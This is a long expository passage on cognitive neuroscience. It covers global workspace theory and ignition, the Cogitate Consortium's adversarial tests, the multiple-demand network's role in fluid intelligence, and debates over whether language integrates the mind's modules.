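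In the neuronal version, the workspace is a network of pyramidal neurons whose long fibres link distant parts of the cortex. Dehaene and Naccache expect these neurons to be spread throughout the brain, but more densely in the prefrontal and parietal cortex and in the parts of the temporal cortex that handle later stages of processing. Some of these areas also help control behaviour in demanding tasks. Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Changeux simulated such a network in 1998. Its workspace units became active during effortful tasks, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour, and they suppressed the habit of reading the word.

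Long fibres are important for some kinds of sharing. They make up most of the corpus callosum, and split-brain patients, who have lost these fibres, can't compare pictures shown on opposite sides of the midline. But long connections could join particular pairs of areas without forming one network that serves them all, so the anatomy allows for a global workspace but doesn't show that one exists.

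### Ignition

The theory predicts that information enters the workspace suddenly. Workspace neurons excite each other in loops, so some of their activity comes back to them. If a weak signal gets back 80 per cent of its strength each time round, only a third of it is left after five rounds. A slightly stronger signal that gets back 120 per cent grows to two and a half times its original size in the same five rounds, and keeps growing until something limits it. Two signals that are almost equal at first can therefore have very different effects. Dehaene and Naccache call this sudden rise *ignition*, and put it at about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus. A signal that fails to ignite causes only a brief wave of activity in specialised areas.

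It is easy to mistake a steep slope for a jump. If average brain activity rises sharply as a sound gets louder, the brain may be switching between two states, or its response may just increase steeply but smoothly. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, told these apart by measuring how much the response to the same sound varied. They played vowels in continuous noise to 20 people, at five levels of loudness, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). If there are two states, a sound that people hear about half the time should produce a mixture of them, so responses to it should vary more than responses to a clearer or fainter sound. When responses are equally noisy in both states, their variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is:

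variance = variance within a state + p × (1 − p) × (distance between the states)²

Here *p* is the share of trials that end in the high state. If the two states are 10 units apart and the standard deviation within each is 2, the overall standard deviation is 2 when all trials end in the same state and 5.4 when half end in each.

Sergent and colleagues found this pattern, but only in later brain activity. For roughly the first 250 milliseconds, the variation between trials stayed flat or rose with loudness. From then until about 700 milliseconds, it was greatest for sounds near the threshold of hearing. People's ratings of how well they heard those sounds also had two peaks, one at about zero and one above the middle of the scale. The researchers could predict fairly well from the brain activity on a single trial whether the person would report hearing the vowel, without using anyone's reports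 to build the prediction.

The two states also appeared in another session, where the same people heard the same sounds but had no task to do with them. The researchers ran this session to check whether the two states came from deciding what to report, since a report is itself a choice between "heard" and "not heard". They occasionally asked participants what was on their minds, and about a fifth of the time it was the sound. The late activity predicted these answers too.

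The results of this session also went against part of the theory. Its supporters had treated a large EEG wave called the P300 as a sign that information had entered the workspace, but the P300 disappeared when people had no task. Sergent and colleagues concluded that the P300 reflects decisions. They suggested that, without a task, information enters a "global playground", a broad network that shares it and holds it for a few hundred milliseconds with no particular goal. When people have something to decide, other brain areas join in and the playground becomes a workspace.

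It remains uncertain how broad that network is. The EEG analysis placed some of the late activity in the frontal lobes even when people had no task, but Sergent and colleagues acknowledge that it may have come from the temporal lobes, which process sound. A local circuit with strong feedback could also have two states. The experiment is therefore good evidence for a sudden change around the time the theory predicts, but much weaker evidence that the change spreads information across the brain.

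Not everyone agrees that people become conscious of a stimulus at ignition. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* describes a rival marker, a negative wave over the back of the head about 200 milliseconds after a picture appears. If experience begins with that wave, ignition may be how the brain makes an existing experience available for other uses.

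### One thing at a time

If signals compete for a single workspace, the signal that gets in should keep the others out. Dehaene and Naccache hold that only one representation can occupy the workspace at a time, and they use this limit to explain some familiar failures to notice things. For instance, people counting passes in a film of a basketball game often fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the middle of the game.

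The *attentional blink* is a more controlled example. People watch letters or words go by at about ten a second and look for two targets. If the second target comes between about 200 and 500 milliseconds after the first, they often miss it, although they usually see it when they can ignore the first. In experiments that Sergent and colleagues review, brain activity from 250 milliseconds after the second target was all-or-none, depending on whether the person saw it. According to the theory, people miss the second target because the first is still occupying the workspace, and later items replace the second before the workspace is free.

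When nothing replaces the second stimulus, the brain can hold it until the workspace is free. For example, when people have to respond quickly to a tone and then to a letter that appears soon after it, their response to the letter is late. Psychologists call this effect the *psychological refractory period*. Suppose that in each task perception takes 100 milliseconds, choosing a response takes 200 and making the movement takes 100, and that only the choice needs the workspace. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the brain identifies it 150 milliseconds after the tone but can't start choosing a response to it until 300, when the choice about the tone is complete. The response therefore comes 550 milliseconds after the letter appears instead of 400. If the letter appears 200 milliseconds or more after the tone, there is no delay.

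Sébastien Marti, Mariano Sigman and Dehaene argued in 2012 that the same bottleneck causes both effects. They may be right, but neither effect shows that whatever gets through the bottleneck is then broadcast. A mechanism that chose one response at a time and shared nothing would cause the same delay. Eric Schumacher and colleagues reported in 2001 that practice can nearly eliminate the delay for some people. That fits the theory if well-practised tasks no longer need the workspace, but it also fits a bottleneck only in choosing responses if those tasks no longer need that step.

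The workspace's capacity is another difficulty. Working memory, which keeps information in mind for a few seconds, holds three or four items by most estimates. If the workspace deals with only one of them at a time, the others must be stored elsewhere. They might persist without continuous neural activity, perhaps as temporary changes in the connections between neurons, and return to the workspace when the person needs them. The theory relies on this kind of storage to explain how people go on seeing something that doesn't change.

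### The Cogitate test

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories in several countries, set out to test that account as part of a comparison between workspace theory and integrated information theory. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the way a network's parts affect each other as a whole, and it is located mainly at the back of the cortex. Giulio Tononi, who developed that theory, and Dehaene both helped to write the plan for the tests, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

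*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 participants. Of these, 120 had functional MRI scans, 102 had the magnetic fields from their brain activity recorded (MEG), and 34 were patients with epilepsy who already had electrodes inside their skulls. They looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot two particular images, such as one face and one object. In that case, the letters and symbols were irrelevant to the task, though people could see them clearly.

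| What the researchers tested | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what a person is seeing | The prefrontal cortex carries this information | The back of the cortex carries it best, and prefrontal activity adds nothing | Both carried the category of the image; only the back reliably carried its orientation; prefrontal activity added nothing |
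| How long the activity lasts | A short prefrontal burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | A prefrontal burst only when the image appeared; lasting activity at some sites at the back |
| Which areas work in step | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Visual areas at the back with each other, for as long as the image lasts | The agreed measure supported neither; a second measure found the brief prefrontal link but no lasting link at the back |

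The most damaging result for workspace theory was the absence of a burst of brain activity when an image disappeared. According to the theory, a burst called ignition puts an image into the workspace. The activity then dies down while the person goes on seeing the image, until another burst replaces it with something else. This is how the theory reconciles short bursts with lasting experience. When a face gives way to a blank screen, what the person sees has clearly changed, so another burst should update the workspace. If it doesn't, either a person can become conscious of a change without ignition, or the theory is wrong about where or how ignition happens.

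Among 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none responded at both the predicted times. The consortium had good reason to think it would have found the second burst if it had occurred, because the same analysis found ten electrodes in visual areas that responded both when an image appeared and when it disappeared. A more flexible search found one prefrontal electrode with both responses, but they came about 150 milliseconds after each change, while the theory predicted 300 to 500. Some of the MEG data looked more like what the theory predicted, but that result depended on the analysis settings, and the signal may have leaked in from visual areas.

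Dehaene told Quanta Magazine that the participants' minds had probably wandered before the images disappeared: "My claim is that consciousness became decoupled from the stimulus." This is possible, because someone who has seen that a letter isn't the face they are looking for has little reason to go on thinking about it, and Sergent and colleagues' participants were usually thinking of something else when they had no task to do with the sounds. But those sounds were faint, while these images were clear and in the middle of the screen. Ferrante and colleagues also found no information about the image in prefrontal activity when it disappeared, even if it belonged to a category that people were searching for. Dehaene's reply would be more convincing if experimenters had asked people at random moments what they were aware of, because that could have shown it to be false.

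Dehaene also pointed to a result that supports his theory. Prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects even when neither was relevant to the task, so the signal doesn't depend on having to report the image. In the patients with electrodes, prefrontal activity distinguished them with about 70 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. But accuracy at the back of the cortex was above 95 per cent, and the prefrontal recordings contained no detectable information about which way a face was turned or which particular image was shown, though the participants must have seen both. Perhaps the relevant prefrontal neurons are too thinly spread for these electrodes to detect, or perhaps much of what people see never reaches the prefrontal cortex.

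The experiment didn't confirm integrated information theory either. Ferrante and colleagues didn't find the lasting synchrony it predicts among areas at the back of the cortex, although they had only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas. Melanie Boly, who supports the theory, said the results showed that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. The results can't show this, because people consciously saw all the images. A study would also need images that people failed to see, to test whether the same activity can occur without experience.

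The consortium's second experiment, which Dehaene preferred, does include that comparison. Images appear while people play a video game similar to Tetris, and the game stops shortly afterwards so that the experimenter can ask whether they saw one. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, which could provide the single-neuron recordings that the human study lacked. A 2026 review of recordings from inside the human skull, *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, finds that they broadly fit theories that locate conscious perception in sensory areas beyond the first ones to receive signals. This is a further problem for the idea that perception becomes conscious through the prefrontal cortex.

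### Sharing information and having an experience

Global workspace theory claims that the brain integrates information by broadcasting it through a workspace, and that information becomes conscious by entering that workspace. People often accept or reject these two claims together. Dehaene and Naccache make both, and write that entry to the workspace is what we call being conscious of something, "nothing more, nothing less".

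The second claim could be false while the first is true. Suppose that activity in visual areas is enough for someone to see which way a face is turned, and that this information enters the workspace only when the person needs it, for example to say "she's looking left". People would then have experiences that never enter the workspace, but the workspace would still connect vision with speech whenever the two had to work together. The Cogitate results fit this possibility rather well. In those results, the prefrontal cortex carried the category of an image but not its orientation. That is a serious problem if everything a person sees must pass through the prefrontal cortex, but solving problems doesn't require broadcasting the orientation of every face a person sees.

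The same explanation could also account for the missing burst. Nobody had to do anything when an image disappeared, so a workspace that handles only useful information could have ignored the blank screen. This explanation keeps the first claim by giving up the second, at least in the form the consortium tested. It also makes the workspace theory harder to test, unless researchers can specify in advance which information counts as useful.

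Ferrante and colleagues distinguish the computational core of global workspace theory, a store that broadcasts its contents, from its proposed location in the brain. They mainly tested the location, so a supporter could still argue that the broadcasting happens elsewhere in the brain. The experiment also had little to do with integration, since people looked at one image at a time, pressed a button when they saw a target, and rarely had to combine information from different sources.

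An experiment that Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene reported in 2009 tests the first claim more directly. People had to add 2 to a digit, or subtract 2 from it, and then compare the result with 5. When the digit appeared too briefly for them to see it consciously, they could still do either step on its own better than chance, but they couldn't use the result of the first step in the second. This fits the idea that specialised processes can work on unseen information but need the workspace to pass results between them. However, a digit that people can't see also produces a weaker signal, and two steps give more chances for error than one. The weak signal, rather than the lack of a workspace, may therefore explain part of the failure.

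Some kinds of integration don't seem to need a global workspace. In the McGurk effect, for example, a person combines sight and sound but is aware only of the result. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, count integration without awareness among the findings that have survived attempts to explain them away. They also note that circuits deep in the brain can choose between competing actions unconsciously. A workspace would therefore be one of several ways the brain combines information, and it would matter most for new combinations that no dedicated circuit handles.

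Evidence for the first claim concerns access consciousness, so it doesn't establish the second either. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) hold that consciousness and intelligence can in principle occur separately, although many features that theories associate with consciousness would also be useful for general intelligence.

The best test of whether a workspace integrates information would be to disable it and leave the specialised processes intact. If the theory is right, people should still manage familiar tasks but fail at tasks that require combining information in new ways. Nobody can do this cleanly in a human brain, because the proposed workspace neurons are spread through areas that also have other functions. The test is easier in an artificial network, and researchers have tried it on the J-space, a small part of a language model's activity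 that resembles a workspace.

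## Control networks and the general factor in test scores

Some of the frontal and parietal areas that Dehaene and Naccache assign to the global workspace become more active in almost any difficult task, such as doing arithmetic, holding things in memory, or telling very similar pictures apart. The neuroscientist John Duncan named a set of these areas the *multiple-demand network*. It includes regions on the outer and inner surfaces of the frontal lobes, in a fold beneath them called the anterior insula, and along a groove in the parietal lobes. If one system coordinates the brain's specialised parts, this network is an obvious candidate. Researchers often study the network through *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems when earlier learning helps little.

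### Breaking a problem into steps

Duncan proposed that the network breaks a task into steps, brings together what the current step needs, and replaces it when the step is done. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes this as assembling the content of each step into a "current mental program". For example, someone following a new recipe needs the weight of the flour at one step and the oven temperature at another.

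Part of the evidence comes from *goal neglect*, in which people break task rules that they understand. In Duncan's test, pairs of letters and digits flash by, and people must report only the letters on one side until a cue tells them whether to switch sides. *Binet's Error* says that testers make sure people understand and remember the instructions, but some people don't follow them. Major frontal damage makes goal neglect much more common. Gick and Holyoak's students also failed to use something they remembered, but unlike the people in Duncan's test, they hadn't been told it was relevant.

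People with lower fluid intelligence make more errors as the number of rules in a task grows. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* notes that even rules people know they won't need can increase their errors on the rest of the task. This fits Duncan's proposal, because extra rules make it harder to pick out the ones that matter now.

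In 2017 Duncan and colleagues redesigned a common reasoning puzzle so that it required little memory, speed or combining of information. The new version was trivial once divided into parts. People with low fluid intelligence still did badly on it, but they did far better when the layout made the parts easier to separate. Low scores on such puzzles may therefore reflect trouble dividing a problem into parts as much as trouble combining information.

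### Measuring what damage takes away

Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 people with lasting damage to a limited part of the cortex. They reported in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010) that damage to each of three parts of the network, two frontal and one parietal, predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage elsewhere did not.

Language areas lie right beside the network, so damage to them might have caused the loss. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues returned to the same 80 patients to separate the effects of damage to each, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018). They mapped the network from scans of 63 healthy people doing a memory task, and the language areas from scans of 220 people reading. The maps showed the proportion of people in whom each point was active, and the researchers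 weighted each patient's damage by these proportions. For example, a lesion that destroyed 2 cubic centimetres where 60 per cent of people show network activity, and 3 where 10 per cent do, would count as 1.5 cubic centimetres of damage to the network.

The researchers didn't have fluid intelligence scores from before the injuries, so they estimated them. They used data from 33 healthy people to work out a formula that predicts scores on two fluid intelligence tests from age and a reading test. They then used the formula to estimate each patient's score before the injury, and counted how far the actual score fell below that estimate as the loss.

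Patients with more network damage tended to have lost more fluid intelligence (the correlation between damage and change was −0.30). Damage to language areas had almost no correlation with that change (0.04). Patients also had to list words beginning with a given letter. After adjustment for fluid intelligence, their scores on this task fell with language damage (−0.28) but not with network damage (0.17).

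A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in loss. Some of the rest must be measurement error, since the researchers had to estimate both the patients' earlier scores and the position of the network in their brains. The study also excluded patients with obvious language disorders, so it is a weaker test of whether severe damage to language areas affects fluid intelligence.

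The results of a larger study partly conflict with this. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, gave 12 pattern puzzles to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and to 165 healthy people. Healthy people solved 8.7 puzzles on average, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes 8.1, those with left frontal damage 7.7 and those with right frontal damage 6.5. After adjusting for age and estimated IQ before the damage, the researchers found that neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network predicted scores among the 176 patients with usable scans.

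The first of these null results is weak because only 23 of the patients had no damage to the network. The second depends on an odd measure of the extent of damage, the percentage of each lesion that lay inside the network. A lesion of 2 cubic centimetres entirely inside the network would score 100 per cent, while a lesion of 40 cubic centimetres with 10 cubic centimetres inside would score 25 per cent, despite destroying five times as much of the network. When Cipolotti and colleagues looked at separate parts of the network, damage to one part in the right frontal lobe did predict lower scores.

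Their results leave a stronger case for the frontal regions of the network than for the parietal part, because patients with damage outside the frontal lobes did about as well as healthy people. However, that group mixed parietal patients with others whose damage was nowhere near the network, which could hide a parietal effect.

Connections between regions may also matter. In *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010) used 241 patients' scores on many tests to measure *g*, the general factor. They linked low *g* to damage in frontal and parietal cortex and in the fibres that join distant areas. In *White matter disconnection of left multiple demand network*, Jiang, Bruss and colleagues (2023) found a similar link between lost connections and poor cognitive control.

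### What the network encodes, and when

Applying a new rule to something you see requires at least two pieces of information, the rule and what you are seeing. In *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, Karimi-Rouzbahani, Rich and Woolgar (2026) looked for both in people's brain activity. A shape appeared in one of four places, two on the left and two on the right, and people responded by pressing one of four buttons. The colour of a central square indicated which of two memorised rules they should use to match the place to a button. They chose the right button 81 per cent of the time and took about 1.7 seconds to respond.

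The researchers scanned 30 people with functional MRI, which shows where activity occurs but not exactly when, and used magnetic recordings (MEG) from another group for the timing. They trained a program to identify the shape's position and the current rule from patterns of activity. They inferred that a region carried this information at a given moment if its MRI activity distinguished the conditions in the same way as the magnetic recordings from that moment.

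Visual areas carried more information about which side the shape was on than about its exact place on that side. The network tended to carry more information about the exact place, which was harder to judge, but the difference was clear in only one frontal region. Information about the rule appeared about 700 milliseconds after the shape, throughout the network but not in visual areas. When timed from the button press, this information peaked in the network 385 to 285 milliseconds before the press and in the first visual areas 130 milliseconds before it. The network may therefore send information about the rule back to visual areas, although a third region could have sent it to both.

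Different parts of the network behaved differently. As the response approached, the outer frontal and parietal regions switched from representing which side the shape was on to representing its exact position. The anterior insula and the inner frontal region changed less, so they may maintain the overall task while the outer regions process the details.

The exact times are doubtful because the researchers calculated each one from group averages and couldn't give a margin of error. One seems impossible, since it has frontal and parietal regions carrying information about the shape's exact position after 40 milliseconds, but the magnetic recordings held no reliable information about that position until 65 milliseconds. The broad order, with the shape first and the rule later, is easier to believe.

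### Deriving a general factor

Fluid intelligence tests predict how well people do on many other tests, so some researchers think the multiple-demand network is the source of *g*. Understanding how *g* is derived from a set of test scores helps in judging that claim.

Since the simplest model treats each correlation as the product of two tests' weights on *g*, researchers can measure the correlations and work backwards to the weights. Suppose puzzles correlate at 0.48 with vocabulary and 0.40 with memory, and vocabulary correlates at 0.30 with memory. Then:

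(weight of puzzles)² = (0.48 × 0.40) ÷ 0.30 = 0.64

The weight of puzzles is therefore 0.8, which makes the weight of vocabulary 0.6 and that of memory 0.5. Three correlations are just enough to find three weights, so these data can't show that the model is wrong. A fourth test would add three correlations but only one weight, so the model might then fail to fit. With a real set of tests, a program finds the weights that best reproduce all the correlations. The model usually also needs narrower factors, because two memory tests tend to correlate more than *g* alone would predict. A person's *g* is then roughly a weighted sum of their scores.

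### Correlations without a common cause

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016 that *g* arises because different tests use overlapping sets of mental processes. They call this *process overlap theory*. Suppose that six processes vary independently from person to person, and that each test score is the sum of three of them:

| Test | Processes that contribute |
|---|---|
| Words | Holding information, switching between rules, vocabulary |
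| Shapes | Switching between rules, resisting distraction, spatial skill |
| Numbers | Holding information, resisting distraction, arithmetic |

Each pair of tests shares one process out of three, so if the processes vary equally, every correlation is one third. A single general factor with a weight of about 0.58 on each test reproduces these correlations perfectly (0.58 × 0.58 is about 0.33). But no process contributes to all three tests, so nothing in the brain would match this *g*.

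Adding the processes together is a simplification, because in Kovacs and Conway's theory strength in one kind of process can't fully make up for weakness in another. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of handling a puzzle's shapes and a 50 per cent chance of keeping track of its rules will solve about 45 per cent of puzzles that require both. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50 per cent. Control processes contribute so much to *g* because they limit performance on many different tests.

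Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that abilities could also become correlated without sharing any processes. In their theory, called *mutualism*, abilities help each other to grow. A child with a good memory learns more words, for example, and knowing more words makes new information easier to remember. A simple version for two abilities is:

final level of an ability = its own limit + 0.2 × final level of the other

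Suppose two children both have a limit of 10 for memory, but one has a limit of 10 for reasoning and the other 20. The first child's memory reaches 12.5 and the second's reaches 14.6, because the second child's better reasoning improves memory more. If the two limits are unrelated across a population and vary equally, the final levels of memory and reasoning still correlate at 0.38.

In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on two occasions and found some support for mutualism. Those who began with better vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and vice versa. Something else, such as good schooling, might have helped both, so the result doesn't show that one caused the other.

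Test scores alone can't show which of these theories is right, because a single common cause, overlapping processes and abilities that help each other develop can all produce the same correlations. The lesion evidence can also be explained without a single common cause. If the multiple-demand network carries out several control processes that many tests need, damage to it would lower scores on all those tests, as process overlap theory predicts. Mutualism describes how abilities develop, so it explains less about why an injury in adulthood would reduce them.

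### Connections across the whole brain

Hilger, Ekman and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligence is associated with the modular structure of intrinsic brain networks*, found almost no correlation between IQ and the modularity measure *Q* in 309 adults scanned while they had no task to do. *Q* measures how separate the brain's modules are, and they calculated it from the way activity in different places rose and fell together. If intelligence depends on integration, one might expect people with higher scores to have less separate modules, and so a lower *Q*. The data were about three times as likely if there was no association as if there was one, which is only moderate evidence for no association.

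Some individual regions did show a link. In people with higher scores, the right anterior insula, which belongs to the multiple-demand network, had a larger share of its connections with other modules. Two regions where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, one on each side of the brain, had a smaller share. These opposite links could cancel out in a measure of the whole brain.

*Temporal stability of functional brain modules associated with human intelligence* (Hilger, Fukushima and colleagues, 2019) again found no link between test scores and average modularity. Its participants came from the same research project, so this isn't an independent confirmation. However, modularity varied less from minute to minute in people with higher scores.

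In *Segregation, integration, and balance of large-scale resting brain networks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied 991 young adults. They compared activity shared by the whole brain with activity that split it into groups of regions, and those groups into smaller ones. They used nine tests to estimate a general factor and three narrower abilities, one of which was *crystallised intelligence*, which covers acquired knowledge such as vocabulary.

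| Study | People | Brain measure | Ability | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilger and colleagues (2017) | 309 | Modularity | IQ | 0.03 |
| Hilger and colleagues (2019) | 281 | Average modularity | IQ | −0.03 |
| Hilger and colleagues (2019) | 281 | Variation in modularity over time | IQ | −0.20 |
| Wang and colleagues | 991 | Leaning towards integration | General factor | 0.09 |
| Wang and colleagues | 991 | Leaning towards integration | Crystallised intelligence | −0.13 |
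| Wang and colleagues | 991 | Leaning towards integration | Processing speed | −0.10 |

On an IQ-type scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points, an association of 0.09 means a difference of about 1.3 points for each standard deviation of the brain measure. People whose brains leaned the other way did slightly better on acquired knowledge and speed, and memory was best in those near the middle. Wang and colleagues did not find equivalent associations with the usual measures of modules at a single level, so other groups need to confirm the result for the general factor using the same method.

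### From differences between people to one person's mind

Most of these results concern how people differ, which can be a poor guide to how any one mind works. Skilled typists, for example, type faster than beginners and make fewer mistakes, but any one typist will make more mistakes by speeding up. A feature that everyone needs may also fail to predict who does better. All 309 people in the first study by Hilger and colleagues had clearly modular brains, with an average *Q* above 0.3. The study therefore can't show how someone would think if their brain had no modules, or if its modules couldn't communicate.

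The lesion studies give more direct evidence, because brain damage removes something from a particular person. They support the view that adults need certain frontal regions, particularly on the right, to solve new problems at their usual level. But they don't establish what those regions contribute, since damage to a system that only kept people alert, or held a list of rules, might lower the same scores.

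Recordings made while people work on a task come closer to showing coordination. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the network carried wrong information when people gave wrong answers. In another, researchers stimulated a right frontal part of the network with magnetic pulses and concluded that this part strengthens information relevant to the task. These findings support Duncan's idea that the network selects the information needed for the current step. They are weaker evidence that the network combines this information, since a region could carry both a rule and the position of a shape without using one to interpret the other.

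A failure to combine would be clearest in a person who can report the position and state the rule, but can't apply the rule to the position. Goal neglect resembles this, although a patient with major frontal damage may also have lost concentration or the will to keep going. Brief magnetic stimulation of healthy people would be a cleaner test if it disrupted their use of a new rule but left them able to report the rule and what they saw.

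## Coordination through language and through competition

Carruthers's idea that language combines the outputs of the mind's modules owes much to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. She argues that human babies share separate systems with other animals, including one for places and one for objects. Each system works well alone, but babies and animals have trouble combining the results of two. Every human language has words for all these subjects and a grammar that lets speakers join them freely. Someone who can say "left of the long wall" and "the blue wall" can also say "left of the blue wall", and Spelke thinks the new phrase makes a new thought possible.

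### Lost in a rectangular room

The main evidence comes from experiments on disoriented people, which follow Ken Cheng's work with rats. Hermer and Spelke (1996) tested children aged 18 to 24 months in a room of about 1.2 by 1.9 metres. Each child watched someone hide an object in a corner, then a parent covered the child's eyes and slowly turned the child round. When the room was all white, its shape was the only cue to the object's location. A corner with a long wall on its left and a short one on its right looks the same as the corner diagonally opposite, so a child who remembered the shape could narrow four corners down to two. The children searched those two about equally often.

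When one of the short walls was blue, the colour distinguished the correct corner from its twin, but the children still searched both. They could use such features to find things as long as they weren't disoriented. Adults in the same room went to the correct corner.

*Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* (Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson, 1999) reports that children who used phrases such as "left of the orange one" did better at these tasks, while age, vocabulary size and non-verbal IQ did not predict success. Language and spatial memory might mature at the same time, so the researchers also tested adults while their language was occupied. Sixteen students repeated newspaper articles aloud as they heard them (*shadowing*) while an experimenter hid some keys and the students turned round at least ten times with their eyes shut. They then searched like the toddlers, choosing between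 the two corners that fitted the room's shape. Once they stopped shadowing, they used the blue wall to tell those corners apart.

Any demanding task might have had this effect, so another 16 students clapped along to a changing rhythm. They did worse than with no extra task, but still favoured the correct corner and used the wall more than shadowers did. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues checked whether clapping was easier than shadowing by having people look for an L among Ts while clapping or shadowing. Clapping seemed at least as disruptive, but with only five people in each group, the check could easily have missed a difference.

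The best experiment tested whether shadowers had failed to notice the colour. An experimenter hid a sticker directly behind a blue or a white wall, then moved both walls out of the room. All but one of 12 shadowers chose the right wall. But when the object was in a box at one end of a wall, shadowers failed to combine the colour with the side. They tended to choose the correct end but were as likely to pick the white wall as the blue one.

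### Larger rooms and clearer instructions

The toddlers' failure depends on the size of the room. In *Children's Use of Landmarks* (2002), Amy Learmonth, Lynn Nadel and Nora Newcombe found that young children ignored the landmark in a small room but used it in a large one. An earlier study had found that children of 17 to 24 months, an age when few can say "left of the blue wall", also used the landmark in a room with four times the original area.

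The adults' failure depends on what they know about the task. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues told them only to try to notice something they would see happen. Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, gave 19 students the same vague instructions. Shadowing made these students worse at using the blue wall, though they still used it more than chance would predict. Another 19 were told beforehand that they would have to find a hidden object, and had one practice trial in silence. Shadowing had no detectable effect on this group. They may have used the practice to prepare a plan in words, but the hiding place changed between trials, so they still had to link a new corner to the wall while shadowing.

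Ratliff and Newcombe also had 16 students picture a block letter and say "yes" or "no" to classify each of its corners. This involves much less language than repeating an article, yet it disrupted their use of the wall more. In *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (2008), they add that neither task had this effect in a larger room. They suggest that people always use both shape and colour and give more weight to whichever they have recorded with more certainty or found more useful.

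Chicks, pigeons, fish and monkeys can also use a room's features along with its shape. Defenders of the language theory answer that these animals had a great deal of training. This is partly convincing, because long practice might teach an animal a rule such as "go to the blue wall and turn left" without enabling it to make other combinations as needed. But in giving this answer, the defenders concede that at least some combinations don't require language.

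Language may instead help people notice what is relevant. Shusterman, Lee and Spelke (2011), in *Cognitive effects of language on human navigation*, tested four-year-olds in the small room with one red wall. The children did much better if the experimenter said "I'm hiding the sticker at the red wall" or "The red wall can help you get the sticker", but not if she said "Look at this pretty red wall". None of these sentences contains "left" or "right", so none describes the combination the child needs. The helpful ones work more like the hint Gick and Holyoak gave their students.

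Spatial words may do more than that for some people. Shusterman and colleagues cite a study of adult signers in Nicaragua in which those who had limited command of the signs for left and right did worse on the task. The study fits Spelke's theory, although those signers also had less experience of language in general.

### Reasoning with severe aphasia

Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues predicted that people with language impairments might search more like children and rats. Judith Bek and colleagues tested this in 2010 and found that people with severe *aphasia*, a loss of language after brain damage, could still use a landmark together with the room's shape.

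Rosemary Varley and colleagues had reported something similar for arithmetic in 2005. They tested three men who could no longer reliably use word order to tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". They could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and work out sums with brackets. The men had kept an ability to handle order and structure in numbers while losing it in sentences.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) collect many such cases in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Some people with severe aphasia can reason about causes, solve logical problems, find their way around and work out what someone else believes. In healthy people, the brain's language areas are largely inactive during arithmetic, logic, reading computer code and thinking about other minds. This agrees with Woolgar and colleagues' finding that damage to language areas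 had almost no relation to lost fluid intelligence. Language can also remain intact when reasoning is impaired, as often happens in schizophrenia, so Fedorenko and colleagues see a double dissociation between language and thought.

These patients had used language for decades before they lost it, so their abilities don't show that a child could develop them without it. Fedorenko and colleagues respond by citing deaf children who grow up for years with little access to any language. These children develop some kinds of reasoning late, but they can still learn mathematics and reason about causes. Being able to do a task without language also doesn't mean that people usually do it that way. A healthy adult may well talk through a problem that a person with aphasia solves differently, though the low activity in language areas suggests that people don't usually rely on language for the tasks tested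 so far.

The rest of their case concerns the form of language. Frequent words tend to be short, for instance, and languages tend to keep related words close together. In the sentence "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between words that depend on each other, counting neighbours as 1, add up to 13 in English word order and 15 in Japanese order, but 20 and 22 in two orders that languages rarely use. Shorter distances make a sentence easier to produce and understand, as one would expect if language is a tool for communication. They might also make it easier to think in sentences, so this is weaker evidence than the patients provide.

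In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull replies that language isn't for anything, and that it creates thoughts, whereas Fedorenko and colleagues say it expresses them. His argument draws on aesthetics and on a theory of grammar. It doesn't explain how people who have lost most of their language can still do so much thinking.

### Agents, robots and the basal ganglia

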